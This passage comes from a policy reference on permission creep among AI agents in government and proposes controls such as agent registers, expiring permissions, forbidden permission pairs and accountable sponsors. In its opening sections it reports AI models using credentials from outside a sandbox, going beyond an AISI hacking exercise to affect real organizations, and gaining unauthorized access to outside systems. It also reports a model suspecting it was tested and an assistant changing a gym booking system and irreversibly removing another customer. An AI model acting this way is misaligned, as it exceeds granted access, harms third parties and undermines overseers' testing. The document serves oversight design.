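In the tool studies, the agents were allowed to use every tool. Anthropic has tested whether its models will also use access they were not given, by running them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

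The large drop shows that developers can reduce this behavior. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict. A low rate in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test.

This behavior is closer to escalation than to permission creep, but the two can combine. An agent with accounts in six systems has more places to find a forgotten password than an agent with an account in only one, so each approved permission may also increase its chance of gaining access that nobody approved.

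The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because the search deliberately included many kinds of transcript, and most of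 those agents may have had no chance to reach real systems. The configuration mistake is also a warning to agencies that an agent's limits depend partly on whether people have correctly described and built the environment it works in.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report of a more everyday case, in which an AI assistant changed the booking system for an Australian gym without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted a place in a class and probably never imagined that the assistant could affect other customers. A caseworker who asks an agent to get a claim through quickly might be equally surprised by what it does to other claims in the queue.

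### The missing government case

None of these incidents involves an agent in routine government use whose access grew, through proper approvals, to a total that officials would not have accepted. The agents at Hugging Face and in the UK exercise were under test, and the gym's booking system was private. The evidence that permission creep among government agents does harm is therefore indirect. It combines evidence about how access accumulates with evidence about how agents use access they don't need.

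Even if no such case were public, that would be weak evidence that the problem is rare. Permission creep breaks no rule when it happens, so it triggers no alert and leaves no incident to report. An agency that discovered an agent had too much access might remove the extra access and have no reason to tell anyone.

Many agents could have dangerous combinations of permissions without any public cases in a given year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 AI agents in federal agencies have such combinations, one in 50 of them causes visible harm in a year, and agencies disclose one in 20 of those harms. The expected number of public cases would be 500 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 0.5 a year. If the cases were independent, there would be about a 60% chance of a year with none.

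A lack of reported cases would be stronger evidence against some harms than others. Claimants complain when their money goes to the wrong account, so if agents were redirecting payments every week, some cases would probably have reached the courts or the press. But when an agent reads tax records it no longer needs, the taxpayers don't know to complain. Hanssen's searches were logged, yet the FBI didn't notice them for years.

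## Controls that limit total access

An agency can't rely on complaints or alerts to reveal that an agent has too much access, so it needs controls that prevent or detect excess access. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published most of the necessary controls, though mainly for use inside one organization. The table lists eight controls.

| Control | What it prevents | Who would run it | Main cost |
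|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for every agent | Agents hidden behind shared or borrowed accounts | The agency's identity office | Setting up accounts and keys |
| Register of agents and permissions, checked against what is running | Unknown agents and forgotten accounts | The identity office, or CISA for a federal register | Getting permission lists out of old systems |
| Expiry by default, with a record of who passed access to whom | Temporary access that becomes permanent | System owners | Renewals, and work that stops when one is late |
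| Ban on agents changing their own permissions | Escalation by the agent itself | System owners | Very little for most agents |
| Withdrawal of unused permissions | Leftovers that nobody chose to keep | System owners | Occasional loss of a permission that the agent rarely uses but does need |
| List of forbidden combinations | One agent holding both halves of a fraud | Finance and security chiefs | Splitting or redesigning some work |
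| Review of all permissions at each new grant | A harmless-looking addition to a dangerous set | The official in the last row | An hour or two per grant |
| One named official answerable for the total | Many partial approvals with nobody judging the whole | A senior official at the agency the agent works for | That official's time |

### A separate identity and a register

Under guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its Five Eyes partners, each agent should have its own identity, secured by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organization should keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorized roles, regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it. The comparison can reveal running agents that have no approval on record, as well as registered agents that are no longer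 running but probably still have accounts that somebody should close.

US civilian agencies already have to do part of this. OMB's *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2019), a memorandum older than today's AI agents, requires agencies to keep the digital identities of AI tools "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed across the agency" and to be able to revoke the tools' credentials. Each agency must also have an office or team that governs identity and access agency-wide, which is the natural place to keep a register. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

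The *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), written by the General Services Administration (GSA) with the council of federal security chiefs, suggests how to carry out the memorandum. It isn't binding, and GSA last revised it in April 2025. Its recommended record for an agent has fields for the people responsible, review dates and how much harm the agent could cause, but none for its permissions, so an agency could fill in every field without knowing what the agent can access.

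The playbook's harm score barely rises as access grows, either. Ordinary accounts add 10 points, whether the agent has one or forty, and going from one administrator account to several adds 5. Access to personal data adds 55. The benefits agent would have received the points for personal data and ordinary accounts in month 0, so the wage records and tax summaries would have added nothing. Its score might have jumped when it started to affect payments, but the score can't reflect the added danger of combining two powers.

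The Marine Corps is planning a register of AI agents. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*, Christopher Clark, the Corps' AI lead, says hackathon participants will help build it and he hopes to start using it by the end of 2026. He wants to know who has which agents and to reduce their number. He also says that a Marine's agent "has access to everything the Marine has access to". An entry for such an agent would reveal little about its access unless the register also looked up the Marine's permissions, and it would go out of date whenever those changed.

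### A register that covers several agencies

The benefits agency's register could list the agent's accounts at that agency, but it might not show what access the tax and payments agencies had granted. This reference proposes a register that covers agents' permissions across agencies, whereas the published guidance calls for each organization to keep its own.

The closest existing equivalent is the annual inventory of AI use cases that OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires from agencies, with limited exceptions. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. But one use case can involve several agents and dozens of accounts. GenAI.mil alone had hundreds of thousands of agents within six months, by CDAO's count.

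Agencies have also had trouble completing the inventory. GAO reviewed earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information. A permissions register that relied on yearly self-reporting would probably have similar gaps. It would also be too slow, because the benefits agent gained five permissions in its first year.

CISA would be a better operator. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program helps agencies install tools that show which devices and users are on their networks and what they are doing. CISA's *Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Architecture* (2023) already includes "non-person entities", a category that covers software. CDM could collect permission lists directly from the systems instead of asking agencies to report them. Connecting old systems would probably be the largest expense.

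Systems would also need a common way to recognize an agent. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, says his office is developing an identity service and planned to begin pilots in working environments in fall 2026 (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026). Civilian agencies could learn from those pilots, but they would still need their own service or permission to use this one.

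A central register would be a valuable target because it would show an attacker which agents can move money, which have leftover permissions and which officials to deceive. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents attract attackers because they gather sensitive data and keys in one place. It doesn't apply this warning to registers, but a register would also gather sensitive information in one place.

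Editing or disabling the register might do more harm than stealing it. If systems refuse every agent that is missing from the register, someone who can edit it can admit a false agent, and someone who can shut it down can block all the real ones.

The government could reduce these risks by leaving the detailed lists with each agency. Before granting a permission, the payment system would send the other agencies a narrow query, such as whether the agent can change payment details anywhere, and receive only a yes or no. The shared part would hold no passwords or keys, and no agent could write to it. Officials would have to log the queries, because someone who sent enough of them could reconstruct the lists. OMB's memorandum is a partial precedent, since it directs selected agencies to offer privacy-protecting services that check a person's details against official records. However, an auditor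 who wanted an agent's complete list would have to go to every agency for it.

### Expiry, grant chains and leftovers

The Five Eyes rule on delegation calls for "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain records who passed access to whom, so an investigator can trace a helper agent's permission back to the person who started the task. It can't record a transfer in which an agent passes on data instead of access, because the agent grants no permission.

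For permissions that people grant directly, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and setting a time limit on its extra permissions, so that the agent returns to a minimal role when the work ends.

When nobody can tie a permission to one task, the system owner has to guess how long the work will take. In month 11, the owner of the payee register couldn't have known that the backlog would clear in month 13. A 90-day limit would have ended the permission in month 14. A six-month limit would have kept it in force until month 17, when the agent gained the power to release payments. Either limit fails if renewal takes one click and a busy owner renews everything.

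The ban on agents changing their own permissions also comes from the Five Eyes guidance. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, also tells owners to prevent an agent from altering its own authority limits. Such a ban would have stopped the cost-cutting agent in Dern's example from using a right it had received by mistake to get more access. It would not have limited the benefits agent, because people had granted all of its permissions. The ban also fails if two agents can change each other's permissions, so it should cover any agent that the restricted agent can instruct.

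Withdrawing unused permissions catches some of what expiry misses, such as a permission that somebody renewed out of habit. Microsoft recommends reviewing access regularly and removing stale permissions. Software could flag any permission an agent hasn't used for 60 days, though one for year-end reports would look stale for most of the year. It is more worrying if a reviewer keeps a permission that the agent uses but doesn't need. In the tests of tool choice, many models readily used powerful tools they didn't need, and an agent that did this with a leftover permission would make it look necessary. Reviewers therefore have to ask what a permission is for, as well as when the agent last used it.

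### Forbidden combinations and new grants

A 2026 blog post by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives an example very close to the benefits agent's dangerous pair of powers. In it, a financial institution's payments agent may prepare wire transfers and reconcile invoices, but it should not change bank account numbers or release funds, because those actions require separate identities and human approval. This rule is stricter than a ban on holding both powers together, since the agent may have neither. It would have blocked the benefits agent's grant in month 11, and people would have had to clear the backlog.

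GSA's playbook also tells agencies to check that an agent's access creates no conflict between duties, but it doesn't list the conflicts, so somebody has to write that list. OMB's memorandum says the group that governs identity in each agency should include staff from the offices of the chief financial officer, the security chief and the senior privacy official. Between them, they should know most of the pairs of duties that are dangerous to combine. The list will fail if exceptions become routine, so each exception should have a named approver and an end date.

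Microsoft calls for mandatory re-approval when an agent's workflow changes materially, and Digital NSW suggests that agencies review and re-approve changes to an agent's tools, data and connections. A reviewer could follow either recommendation by looking only at the change. This reference proposes requiring a review of all the access an agent holds whenever it receives a new permission.

The benefits agent shows why the timing of reviews matters. GSA recommends that the people responsible for an agent reconfirm their role every 12 months, or every six for the most harmful agents. If the agency had also reviewed the agent's access every six months, the power over bank details would have passed the month 12 review because the backlog had not yet cleared. By the next review, in month 18, the agent already had the power to release payments. A review triggered by new grants would have happened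 in month 14, when the agent received access to tax summaries. The backlog had cleared in month 13, so the reviewer would have had good reason to remove the power over bank details.

Agencies would still need scheduled reviews, because an agent that stopped receiving permissions would otherwise never be reviewed again. Reviews triggered by new grants can also miss a change to a role. If an administrator adds a power to a role that 30 agents already hold, all 30 gain it without a new grant. Any increase in what an agent can do should therefore trigger a review. In one of GSA's examples, the agency reassesses a low-risk agent whenever its code changes. A trigger based on code changes would be too narrow, because an agent can gain access while its code stays the same.

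The staff time needed for these reviews looks manageable. The benefits agent received six permissions after its first, or four a year. If each review took two hours, 1,000 such agents would need 8,000 hours a year, the work of about four full-time employees. At the Agriculture Department, which is short of staff, an official said that constant human involvement had become "untenable", according to Will. An agency in that position could have software compare each request with the list of forbidden combinations and send only the matches to a person. This would save time but, unlike a full review, would not find leftover permissions.

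### An official who answers for the total

GSA's playbook gives most agents a sponsor, who is a federal employee responsible for the agent's compliance, and a custodian, who manages the agent day to day. For highly consequential agents, it suggests a sponsor at the level of the agency's chief information officer or security chief. Digital NSW recommends one accountable owner per agent and another to oversee any workflow that involves several agents. The Five Eyes guidance tells organizations to state in their policies who owns the risk.

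None of these documents gives that person a say over access that another agency grants. This reference proposes that no agency's system should add to an agent's permissions without the signature of the agent's sponsor. System owners could still refuse access, so the sponsor could not force another agency to open its records. For the benefits agent, the sponsor would be a senior official at the benefits agency, ideally the one who authorized the agent as a system.

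OMB requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who could fill this role, but part of that officer's job is to champion the agency's AI goals, which makes it harder to turn down a popular agent. The interagency council that OMB chairs would be more useful for agreeing on the signature rule.

The custodian could become a new weak point, because GSA's playbook says this person should have access comparable to the agent's. The benefits agent's custodian would then be able to change bank details and release payments too, so the list of forbidden combinations has to also cover the people who run agents.

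Making someone answerable for every agent also takes time. GSA aims for custodians to spend under five hours a week managing agents, and Digital NSW suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner. At five per owner, half a million agents would need 100,000 owners. If each owner spent five hours a week managing them, the total would equal the work of 12,500 full-time employees. Agencies should therefore reserve senior sponsors for agents that can change records, move money or read sensitive data, and let staff answer for agents that tidy their own documents. Even then, a sponsor may sign without reading, as some approvers evidently did at the Treasury.

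### The benefits agent with the controls in place

The effect on the benefits agent depends on whether the backlog of bank details has cleared by month 18.

| Backlog | Controls | Permissions | Pairs | Holds the dangerous pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared in month 13 | None | 7 | 21 | Yes |
| Cleared in month 13 | Expiry when the work ends | 5 | 10 | No |
| Still under way | Expiry when the work ends | 6 | 15 | Yes |
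| Still under way | Expiry and a list of forbidden combinations | 5 | 10 | No |

Expiry is enough in the original case. It removes the power over bank details and the access to tax summaries, leaving five permissions, which form ten pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2). Seven of those pairs span two agencies, down from 14.

If work on the backlog is still under way, the agent needs both powers, so expiry removes neither. Only the rule on combinations blocks the grant in month 17, and the agency would have to assign payment release to a person or a separate agent. The agent again has five permissions, which form ten pairs, but the set of permissions is different.

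At least one of the ten pairs in the original case is risky. The agent can still record the result of a check in a case file and then release the payment that was waiting for that check. If it accepted a forged payslip, it could approve a false claim and pay it. The agency might tolerate this for small payments and require a person to confirm large ones. Whoever writes the list has to make that decision, and could easily overlook the pair because writing case notes sounds like clerical work.

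Neither expiry nor the list can recover information the agent has already read. The agent read tax summaries between months 14 and 16, and whatever it copied into case notes or its own memory remains after the permission ends. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The agency could use such a log to work out which claimants' tax data to look for and delete, but it couldn't undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read the notes.

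The effects of the agent's past actions also last. If the agent changed bank details on a false request in month 12, they would still be wrong in month 17, so the payment system would also have to check recent changes before it paid.

### Which controls each side could accept

People who think the existing rules suffice could accept most of the package within a single agency, where it would mean applying those rules thoroughly. They might resist the cross-agency query and the sponsor's signature, which create duties that no agency has now. Researchers who favor short-lived permissions would rely mainly on expiry and treat reviews as a backup. Those who want officials to judge combined access would insist on the list and the grant-triggered review, because an agent can be dangerous even without leftover permissions.

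Supporters of restraint could accept all eight controls and still want to keep the agent out of claimants' files for now. Privacy advocates would probably want the register to record the purpose of each permission, so that an official couldn't quietly use old access for a new purpose.

Supporters of wide access would be the hardest to persuade, since short expiry dates and extra signatures slow the work down. Cossa gave them a reason to accept some controls when he told a Defense Intelligence Agency conference that security can help the mission, according to Breaking Defense. He said reliable identities and detailed permissions can get data to the people and functions that need it. That argument works best for separate identities and registers, which could let an agency approve a request quickly because it already knows what the agent is and what access it has.

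All of them could probably adopt five of the controls inside each agency: separate identities, a register, a ban on agents changing their own permissions, the withdrawal of unused permissions and a named official. A short list of forbidden combinations of payment permissions might also win general support, because accountants already apply such rules to people. Without that list, the five controls would still have removed the benefits agent's leftover permissions. But if the backlog had continued, the agent could still have redirected money unless the named official noticed that it held both of the permissions needed to do so.
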